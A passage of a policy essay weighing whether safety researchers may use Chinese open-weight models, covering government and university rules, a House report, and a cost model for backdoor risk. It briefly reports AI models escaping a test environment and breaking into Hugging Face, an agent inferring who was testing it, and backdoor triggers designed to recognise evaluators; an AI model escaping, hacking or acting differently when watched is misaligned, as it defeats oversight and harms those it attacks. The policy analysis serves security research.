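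The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, took a narrower approach. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a contract clause that took effect on 19 October and applies only when the government is buying AI. AI that a contractor uses internally is normally exempt, as long as the contractor doesn't deliver it to the government or give the government access to it. A research team that studies Qwen and delivers a written report should therefore usually be exempt.

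The clause also lets the main contractor skip its foreign-control requirements for a fully open model, whose developer has published the architecture, weights, code and training data. OLMo could qualify for this exception, but Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss could not, because open weights alone aren't enough. The exception suits the backdoor problem better than a list of companies, because auditors can search published training data for planted examples, although a clean search can't rule out a backdoor.

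### How universities read vague rules

Public universities often have to apply rules that state officials wrote for office computers. *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) announced the broadest expansion of such rules so far. Texas had prohibited DeepSeek on state devices since January 2025. A year later it added Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other AI developers, including Baidu and MiniMax, so the list now covers the developers of all four main Chinese model families. The governor said he was concerned that hostile countries harvest user data through AI and other products.

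When a rule prohibits a company, it can be unclear which of its products are covered. Texas Southmost College's *Prohibited Technologies* (2026) reproduces the list under the heading "Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers", where the entry for Qwen's developer is just "Alibaba". That might mean Alibaba's apps and websites, or everything the company has made.

The Texas A&M University System had to decide whether Texas's DeepSeek ban covered the open-source model. McLarty noted in *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance* that the state had not clarified this, but presumed that the ban covered the company and all its products because the prohibited technology list includes developers as well as applications. The system's universities had to prevent people from using the model on university equipment, and on their own devices when doing state business. They could apply for an exception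 through an existing process.

Texas A&M System's *Prohibited Technology* (2026), a guideline in force since May, refers readers to the state's current list. If the universities read "Alibaba" as McLarty read "DeepSeek", they now also prohibit Qwen, even on a disconnected machine. That would harm safety research far more than the original ban.

Other Texas universities start from the same list but don't all describe it the same way. UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* lists "DeepSeek (app)", which suggests that the weights are allowed. It also defines university business to include accessing university data or systems for research, so researchers can't avoid the rule by using their own laptops. The University of Houston System's *Prohibited Technology Exception Request* form has boxes for research and teaching, and applicants can ask for a permanent exception. Texas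 State University's *Standards for Technologies Prohibited by Regulation* (2022) allows only the president to grant exceptions. So an interpretability researcher could need no permission in Austin, a form in Houston and the president's approval at Texas State.

A second Texas list contains many of the same names as the first, so the two are easy to confuse. According to UNT Health's *Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board (THECB)*, the second list stops universities from signing or renewing contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software. It doesn't apply to a researcher who downloads free weights for an experiment.

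Virginia's order bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state devices, and bars anyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Read literally, this includes weights, so the order could have had the same result as the one in Texas. But Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek* (2025) treats it as a ban on the website and the app. The university sends researchers who want to work with downloaded models to its Advanced Research Computing centre for guidance. This is sensible, because the centre's staff are likely to know how to block outbound traffic and keep passwords off a machine.

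Alfred State, a public college in New York, has a stricter rule. Its *Restricted App* (2025) prohibits downloading or using DeepSeek AI on college systems, but researchers can apply for an exception. The provost, the director of technology services and the information security officer review each request. Three reviewers may be too many for a small offline experiment, but the rule identifies whom researchers should ask, unlike the Idaho memo.

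The University of British Columbia separates the app from the model more clearly than any of the American universities. UBC (2025) considers DeepSeek's apps a high privacy and security risk and blocks them on its network. It describes the model as "not currently known to be high risk" when downloaded from a reputable source, and suggests it as an alternative for people who can no longer use the app. The policy dates from March 2025, before CrowdStrike reported that R1 sometimes wrote worse code for groups Beijing dislikes. However, that finding wouldn't justify keeping the model from researchers who study its activations.

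The Canadian rule has a different weakness, which is that it sets no special conditions for a downloaded model that runs as an agent. British Columbia's rule on DeepSeek permits both the offline interpretability work and the coding agent in the earlier example, although the agent's expected loss was about 300 times as high. Idaho's rule forbids both unless an exception is granted. Neither rule requires the coding team to use a sandbox, which would reduce the risk far more than it would hinder the work.

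### Rules in other countries

The best-known restrictions outside North America apply to government devices or the DeepSeek service, so they have little direct effect on research with downloaded weights. GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon* reports that Australia and Taiwan blocked DeepSeek on government devices in early 2025. South Korea also restricted it on government computers that February.

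Australia's rule comes closest to covering model weights. *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount*, an article on the technology company Introl's blog, describes an order that requires government bodies to remove all DeepSeek products from their devices but exempts corporate bodies such as Australia Post. "All products" could include a model downloaded to a government scientist's computer. The order affects a university only if the university counts as a government body under it or adopts the same policy voluntarily.

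Unlike the others, Italy banned DeepSeek for the whole population, but it did so on privacy grounds, which don't apply to a model running on a laboratory's own computer.

### What an Entity List entry does

People who want tougher action against Chinese developers often suggest adding them to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not send certain goods, software or technology without a licence. Listing an organisation does not generally stop Americans from receiving what it publishes.

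Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes in a report on Chinese models, but the weights of Zhipu's GLM models remain public. US researchers can still download GLM-5.3, and CAISI has tested an earlier version. So if the department also listed DeepSeek or Moonshot, their published models would remain legal to use, and copies already on laboratory computers would still work.

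A listing does complicate contact with the company. Suppose a safety researcher finds a serious flaw in GLM-5.3 and wants to warn Zhipu privately. If the warning includes unpublished software or technical data, the researcher may need a licence to send it. Publishing the details would normally avoid the problem, since export controls generally exempt published information, but it would also tell attackers about the flaw. The same licensing problem arises when researchers share unpublished technical material in joint projects with Zhipu's staff or in prompts to Zhipu's API.

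Listing a company also has indirect effects. The company has more trouble buying American chips, which may delay its later models or make them worse. University compliance offices check partners against such lists, and a cautious one might object to a download that the law allows. A listing can also make a developer a "covered artificial intelligence company" under section 1532, but being based in China is already enough.

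None of this makes a downloaded model safer, because a licence requirement can't remove a backdoor from a file. The case for listing a developer therefore has to rest on what the company does with American technology. Fear of losing access to existing weights isn't a good reason for researchers to oppose a listing, because that access would be restricted under a different law.

### The House report and its recommendations

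On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes its subject as the use of Chinese open-weight models in American companies' consumer platforms. The committees began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and later examined the delivery company DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) has a similar focus on business software and on systems with access to sensitive commercial or personal information. A model's output can have wide effects in these settings, so conclusions about them don't automatically apply to a laboratory.

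The first two of the report's five findings are that American businesses already use Chinese models widely, often in ways that are hard to trace, and that they do so because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The committees add that no American open-weight model offers a comparable combination of low price and good performance, even after the October releases from Meta and Reflection.

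The third finding is an accusation that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models, and the fourth is a claim that open weights are a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The fifth, which is the most relevant to the dispute over research, is that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is correct, because benchmark scores reveal little about backdoors. But it is a reason for more people to examine the models with better methods, which requires running them.

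*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for establishing where a model came from, and an AI "bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

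The bar on federal contract work is the recommendation most likely to affect researchers, and its effect would depend on the wording. Congress could copy the contractor rule from section 1532 and apply it to every Chinese developer and every federal agency. A university team working under any federal contract would be unable to use Qwen, even for offline experiments, unless the law allowed waivers. Congress could instead copy the purchasing clause, which mostly doesn't cover what contractors use internally. The government would still avoid buying products that contain Chinese models, and interpretability research would continue much as it does now.

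The second version would address most of what the committees investigated. If Congress prefers the first, it could limit the damage by exempting work on machines with no outside connection and no government data. This exemption would be easier to administer than individual waivers because laboratories could check for themselves whether they qualified.

A badly drafted ban would conflict with the proposal to evaluate Chinese models systematically, since government evaluators often rely on contractors. Tracing where models come from would take researchers little extra work, because a laboratory that publishes a model organism should name the base model anyway. A common standard would help others find out that a supposedly American model began as Qwen.

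### Bills before Congress

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, is also promoting the No Adversarial AI Act. The committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal computer systems. That would extend the order on DeepSeek to Qwen, Kimi and GLM. The bill would not affect university computers unless they counted as federal systems, but it would affect government scientists, and CAISI could need an exception for most of its work on Chinese models.

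Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises a much narrower Senate bill, which covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer or a company High Flyer owns. Like the section on intelligence agencies, the bill targets the chatbot, and the DHS order has already gone further.

A bill that advanced in September 2026 would try to influence which models people use. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as promoting American open-source models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. The publicity could mislead researchers if it treated an app that collects user data and model weights run offline as the same danger. Promoting American models could be more useful, especially if it led to a recent family of them in many sizes, with base versions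 and published training data.

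## The arguments for and against limits, premise by premise

Almost nobody in the public debate argues for either a ban that would cover offline research or no limits at all. Most participants have companies and government agencies in mind, so their arguments have to be extended to cover laboratories, where some of the premises apply better than others.

### The case for a broad limit

The case for a broad limit, under which safety researchers would stop using Chinese models, rests on four claims. The first is that the Chinese state could get a developer to plant a backdoor, and the second is that no check can rule one out. The third is that safety researchers have access that an intelligence service would want, in some cases to frontier companies' unreleased models. The fourth is that Western models can do the same job.

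Remler (2026) defends the claim about the state in detail in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He cites the duty to assist intelligence work and China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. In his view, "any company can function as an instrument of state power".

But a developer that published a backdoored model would be making the evidence public. If somebody found the backdoor, foreign users would leave, and Beijing wants those users. Beijing also has other ways to get secrets. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, mentions buying data from vendors, recruiting experts and hacking. Defenders of the claim can reply that a backdoor with a narrow trigger is unlikely to be found, and that Chinese hackers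 have already broken into American critical infrastructure, in the Volt Typhoon campaign. So the claim is sound as a statement of what could happen, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

Fedasiuk accepts the claim about checks, writing that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor", even in a mid-sized model. One can object that laboratories don't demand such a guarantee from anything else they run, including their operating systems. It is fair to reply that programmers can at least read source code and fix what they find, whereas nobody can read weights that way. But it follows only that some risk remains, and whether a risk of, say, 1.4% is too high depends on what the model can access.

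The claim about access is true of some organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and AISI, which all test frontier companies' models. A trigger could be designed to recognise these organisations, since an agent in one of AISI's sandboxes worked out who was running it. However, only particular accounts and machines have this access, and a disconnected machine used to read activations needs no passwords or link to a frontier company. Supporters of a limit can answer that people carry files between machines, and that a company might adopt a flawed safety method from a published paper. Reviewing exported code and repeating results on a second model would deal with most of these risks. The claim about access is therefore a good reason to keep Chinese models away from any machine that can reach unreleased frontier models, but not to restrict a doctoral student's offline server.

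An incident in July 2026 tested the claim about substitutes. OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Lawfare), Uren (2026) writes that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safety rules blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. The company then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Uren concludes that an outright ban on foreign open-weight models makes no sense.

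Supporters of a limit can reply that a Western open model might now be an adequate substitute, since Meta and Reflection released theirs in October. This is becoming true for many projects, but research on the Chinese models themselves still requires those models.

Even if all four claims were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the argument compares using the models with giving them up and leaves out using them in isolation. Rosenquist, in *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, objects that a sweeping ban would "ignore the other compensating controls that could manage risks". Supporters of the argument would have to add the premise that isolation isn't good enough. Anthropic and others have misconfigured sandboxes, which is some evidence for that premise, but those incidents involved agents.

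### The case against any limit

The case against limits also has four premises: nobody has confirmed a backdoor in a major Chinese model, weights on an offline machine can't send data anywhere, Western weights are just as opaque, and research on Chinese models protects everyone.

Lambert made the point about data in a remark, quoted by Willison, that weights alone reveal nothing to their creators. He opposes bans on open models in general, as he and Xu argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, and in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) he warns that policy could make them "a permanent second class citizen". These views don't imply that a laboratory should give a Chinese model unrestricted access to its passwords.

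The chairmen of the two House committees respond to the premise that nobody has confirmed a backdoor by citing Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones. In the foreword to their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they write that the warning about these products came early and "the response came far too late". A government that waits for proof may get it only after the damage is done. The chairmen also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than the public does. But none of the report's five headline findings is that a Chinese model contains a backdoor, and the chairmen would have had good reason to announce one if they could.

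The premise about offline weights is correct, and running a model on a disconnected machine nearly eliminates the risk of data theft. But the model can still produce false results, or unsafe code that is later used elsewhere. Remler grants in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) that a model running on American hardware sends no data to China, but he considers this insufficient, partly because "code written for a startup today may end up with a defense contractor tomorrow". Researchers also publish their code, so a laboratory can keep the benefit of working offline only if somebody reviews what the model wrote before it leaves the machine.

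Opponents of limits most often overreach when they argue from opacity, because two models can be equally hard to inspect without being equally likely to contain something harmful. Western weights are as hard to inspect as Chinese ones, and Lohn thinks that Chinese leaders have the same worries about foreign models, including that developers could trigger them. Remler cites the American ban in June 2024 on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Commerce Department reasoned that Russian law could compel the company to help the country's intelligence services, however well its product worked.

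The Commerce Department's reasoning in the Kaspersky case depended on the privileged access that antivirus software has to its users' systems. A coding agent with credentials has similar access, but a weight file on a disconnected machine has none. The case therefore supports stricter treatment of Chinese agents but has little bearing on interpretability research.

Large technology companies have argued that research protects everyone. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* quotes a letter in which a Silicon Valley coalition wrote that "AI safety may depend on giving more people the ability to test" models. Such companies aren't neutral. Nvidia and Dell, which signed a July letter defending open models, sell the hardware that runs them. Still, the argument is sound for research that tests Chinese models, because outsiders found most of the flaws the public knows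 about. It's weak for a project that uses Qwen only because it was convenient. If a study of refusals would work equally well on Gemma, using Gemma would protect people just as much.

### The case for a rule based on use

The argument for a use-based rule is that uses differ in exposure far more than developers plausibly differ in trustworthiness. In the earlier example, the coding agent's expected loss was about 300 times that of the offline team using the same model. Since isolation lowers exposure at a modest cost, the rule should depend on what the model can access.

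Several writers lean this way, though they were not writing about laboratories. Meinhardt and colleagues, in a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), want policy to rest on "a granular understanding of real-world deployment". JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, urges regulators to focus on "conduct, not code". MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes mandatory safety testing for models of any origin, but this would examine the model instead of its use. Because no test reliably detects a backdoor, a model that passed would still need a sandbox when it ran as an agent.

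The most obvious objection is that researchers misjudge their own exposure, as Anthropic did with its test environment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whom Smalley quotes, expects companies and utilities to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost", and there is no reason to think academics would act differently.

The rule should not depend on anyone's judgement of risk. Its criteria can be whether the machine has an outside connection, whether it stores credentials, and whether anything executes the model's output. An administrator can check the first two directly, and a group that can't say whether anything executes the output gets the stricter treatment.

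The way a project uses a model also changes over time. A team might start by reading activations, then have the model write a plotting script, and a few months later connect it to the cluster as an agent because it has been useful. Remler similarly calls the line between critical and ordinary commercial uses "unstable". A form that a researcher fills in once at the start of a project doesn't account for later changes. A permission tied to the machine works better, because if an administrator has blocked outbound traffic, the team has to ask for the block to be removed.

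Supporters of a ban can still argue that it is easier to enforce, but Fedasiuk calls a national ban "unenforceable in practice". Their argument is stronger within a single institution, where an IT department can search the computers it manages for the names and hashes of known files without understanding the research. Even there, a ban may not be easier to enforce. The search would miss renamed, compressed and fine-tuned copies, and a ban pushes the most determined users onto personal laptops, where there is no sandbox and no log. Someone would also have to decide which models count as Chinese.

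### Is this Huawei again?

The chairmen open their foreword with the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 a House committee warned that the companies' equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen expect the problem to be worse with AI, because physical inspection won't find a model, and companies can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

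The comparison is persuasive for those products. A customer-service system or programming tool may contain a Chinese model that its users have never heard of, and the longer the model stays there, the more other software depends on it.

Using a model for research differs from running network equipment in several ways. A base station has to stay connected because it carries other people's calls, while an interpretability team can run its model on a machine with no connection. Network equipment also receives software updates from its manufacturer, whereas a weight file stays the same until somebody replaces it. And researchers normally name the model they used, because others need to know it to repeat the work.

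Replacing the models would also cost far less than the Huawei programme. The chairmen write that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work", which is about right for a large interpretability project. But at the earlier estimate of $4,000 per project, moving 1,000 projects to other models would cost $4 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of the Huawei programme. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be less than a hundredth.

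This matters because the lesson of Huawei is mainly about timing. Acting early would have been cheap, but carriers kept installing equipment, which made acting late expensive. A laboratory that keeps using Qwen also accumulates tools, baselines and model organisms built on it, but most projects end within a few years, and the next one can start with a different model. Waiting for better evidence therefore does much less harm to research than it did to the telephone network.

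Published model organisms are the exception, because a fine-tuned Qwen model can spread under a new name, as the chairmen describe. Laboratories can reduce this problem by naming the base model, and the US government is considering a similar disclosure rule for businesses. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Fedasiuk supports disclosure but expects it to "catch the negligent, not the indifferent".

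### Distillation, misuse and dependence

The most prominent charge against Chinese developers is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This is a separate complaint from backdoors. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and two other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through proxies that hid who was sending the queries.

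Some of the advisory's details are odd. It dates DeepSeek's campaign for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The sources for Moonshot include one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose licence allows almost any use. People also disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' performance. Uren reports that Lambert thinks its impact is overstated, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts it can account for Kimi K3's performance. Lohn adds that it isn't clear which American law, if any, prohibits distillation.

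Even if the agencies are right about everything, the wrong would lie in how the companies obtained their training data, and a researcher who downloads free weights neither repeats nor funds it. The three immediate actions the agencies recommend are all for American AI companies and concern detecting and hindering the extraction. One could favour a boycott on principle, but that would be a sanction rather than a security measure, and governments have sanctions that hurt the companies more.

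Distillation does affect the quality of research. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, so a researcher who finds the same behaviour in both models may have only one piece of evidence rather than two. The agencies also advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" that they suspect a distiller will collect, and Lohn mentions leaked Anthropic code with a routine for poisoning copycat models. An American company could therefore have planted some of the strange behaviour in a Chinese model, a possibility to consider before blaming Beijing for a suspicious trigger.

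The second charge is that Chinese open models help criminals. The chairmen cite an American developer as saying that Zhipu's newest open model can build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. They add that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

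This is a serious argument about whether developers should publish such weights. Even Lambert acknowledges, on an Interconnects AI podcast, that the danger of cyberattacks may make releasing models above some level of capability "morally grey". But the argument has little bearing on research, because attackers already have the files and will keep them whether or not a university deletes its copy. If anything, defenders need more people who understand these models. The argument does support one limit, that researchers should be careful about publishing versions with the safeguards removed, but this applies equally to gpt-oss and Muse.

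The third charge is that Chinese models make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", in which cheap exports create that dependence. Safety researchers contribute to this a little, because every tool they build for Qwen makes Qwen more attractive to the next user. Fedasiuk doubts that restrictions would solve the problem. He writes that where users choose models on cost, "restricting Chinese models will not make American alternatives more attractive", and that the alternatives have to be better products.

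Researchers who moved to closed American models would also exchange one dependence for another. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, Lawfare). Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. A researcher in Toronto or Berlin who had been using Fable 5 lost it overnight, but a colleague with a downloaded copy of Qwen could keep using it.

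### If Beijing stops the releases

The Chinese government may settle part of the dispute itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not API access.

Six days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes the account's assurance that companies can continue commercialising their products "as usual". Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't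 cutting off the supply now but wants everyone to know that it can.

Graham Webster, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, had reached a similar view before the proposal. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop the releases but thinks it "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance" between openness and control. He thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to prompt a crackdown, since the state already watches its domestic internet closely, and finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible cause. Uren also suspects that highly capable open models will soon stop being released so often.

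The proposed controls would be the worst combination for safety research because they would restrict the downloadable weights, which researchers can study offline, but not the API, which sends prompts to China and is useless for interpretability.

The possibility that new Chinese weights will stop appearing affects the argument over Western limits in two ways. A long-term ban would deprive researchers of less than it seems, because there might be few new models to lose. But the copies available today would become harder to replace. A laboratory that expects to need a model can download it now, check its hashes and store it. An institution that forbids the download can change its mind later, but by then the developer's own repository may have closed, leaving only copies from strangers. Delay made the Huawei problem more expensive to fix, but here a hasty ban could do more harm than waiting.

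### The break-even condition

A laboratory that isolates a model has already removed part of the risk, so a limit should get credit only for what it removes beyond that. It is worth having when the extra loss it prevents exceeds the value of the research it removes:

(p − s) × t × r × L > V

p is the probability that the Chinese model has a backdoor after any checks, and s is the same probability for the substitute. t is the probability that the trigger occurs, and r is the probability that harmful output then reaches something valuable despite the isolation. L is the resulting loss, and V is the value of the research that the limit prevents, plus the work of switching models. The sandbox cancels out of the comparison because an agent needs one whoever developed it.

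For the two teams in the earlier example, p is 1.4% and s is 0.1%. The offline team has t = 5%, r = 10% and L = $200,000, so a limit would prevent a loss of $13 a year. The coding agent in a well-built sandbox has t = 30%, r = 5% and L = $2 million, so a limit would prevent a loss of $390.

If switching costs the offline team $4,000, spread over a two-year project, and the substitute is just as good for its purposes, V is $2,000 a year. The coding team can probably switch to a closed American model in two or three days, so its V might be $500 a year, excluding any fees. All these inputs are guesses, so the table changes one assumption at a time to show which of them matter.

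| Assumption changed | Loss prevented per year, offline work (V = $2,000) | Loss prevented per year, sandboxed agent (V = $500) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13 | $390 |
| The Chinese model has a 10% chance of a backdoor | $99 | $2,970 |
| The trigger is certain to occur | $260 | $1,300 |
| Harmful output reaches something valuable half the time | $65 | $3,900 |
| The loss is ten times as large | $130 | $3,900 |

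None of the changes justifies limiting the offline work. Even if the model were certain to contain a backdoor, a limit would prevent only about $1,000 in losses a year, half of what it would cost. Whether a limit is justified here depends on the size of the loss, because that is the only factor on the left-hand side with no maximum. A false result would have to cost about $31 million for the limit to break even.

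Changing several assumptions at once can reach the threshold with a smaller change to each. Someone who puts the chance of a backdoor at 10% and the cost of a false safety result at $5 million would get about $2,500 a year, enough to justify the limit. This is the most defensible argument for restricting offline work, and it applies to research whose conclusions frontier companies will act on directly. However, confirming the result on a second model would remove most of the case for the limit.

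A single backdoor could also affect many laboratories at once, which an average does not show. Suppose that 1,000 offline teams use the same model, and that a ban would cost them $2 million a year in research. If the model did have a backdoor, the ban would prevent losses of about $1 million a year, so it would still cost more than it saved.

Drift could change the result for offline work, because some offline projects may end up running the model as an agent with no sandbox. Avoiding the Chinese model prevents a loss of $3,900 a year for each project that does. At that rate, a ban on offline work would pay for itself only if just over half of all offline projects drifted this way. An institution with that much drift has a supervision problem that changing models won't fix.

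The sandboxed agent starts close to the threshold, and each change in the table pushes it over. If the sandbox fails, the loss that a limit prevents rises tenfold, so a team that hasn't tested its isolation should assume the limit is worthwhile.

But V, the value the Chinese model adds over the best alternative, matters most for agentic work because it varies the most. If a closed American model does the job better, V is negative, and there is no reason to use the Chinese model even if the risk of a backdoor is tiny. If the project studies how Chinese models behave as agents, V is the value of the whole project because no substitute exists. If that value is $50,000 a year, the study would be worth continuing in a working sandbox even if the model were certain to contain a backdoor, since the expected loss would be about $30,000. If the sandbox failed, the expected loss would be about $300,000,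 and the team should pause the study until it had fixed the sandbox.
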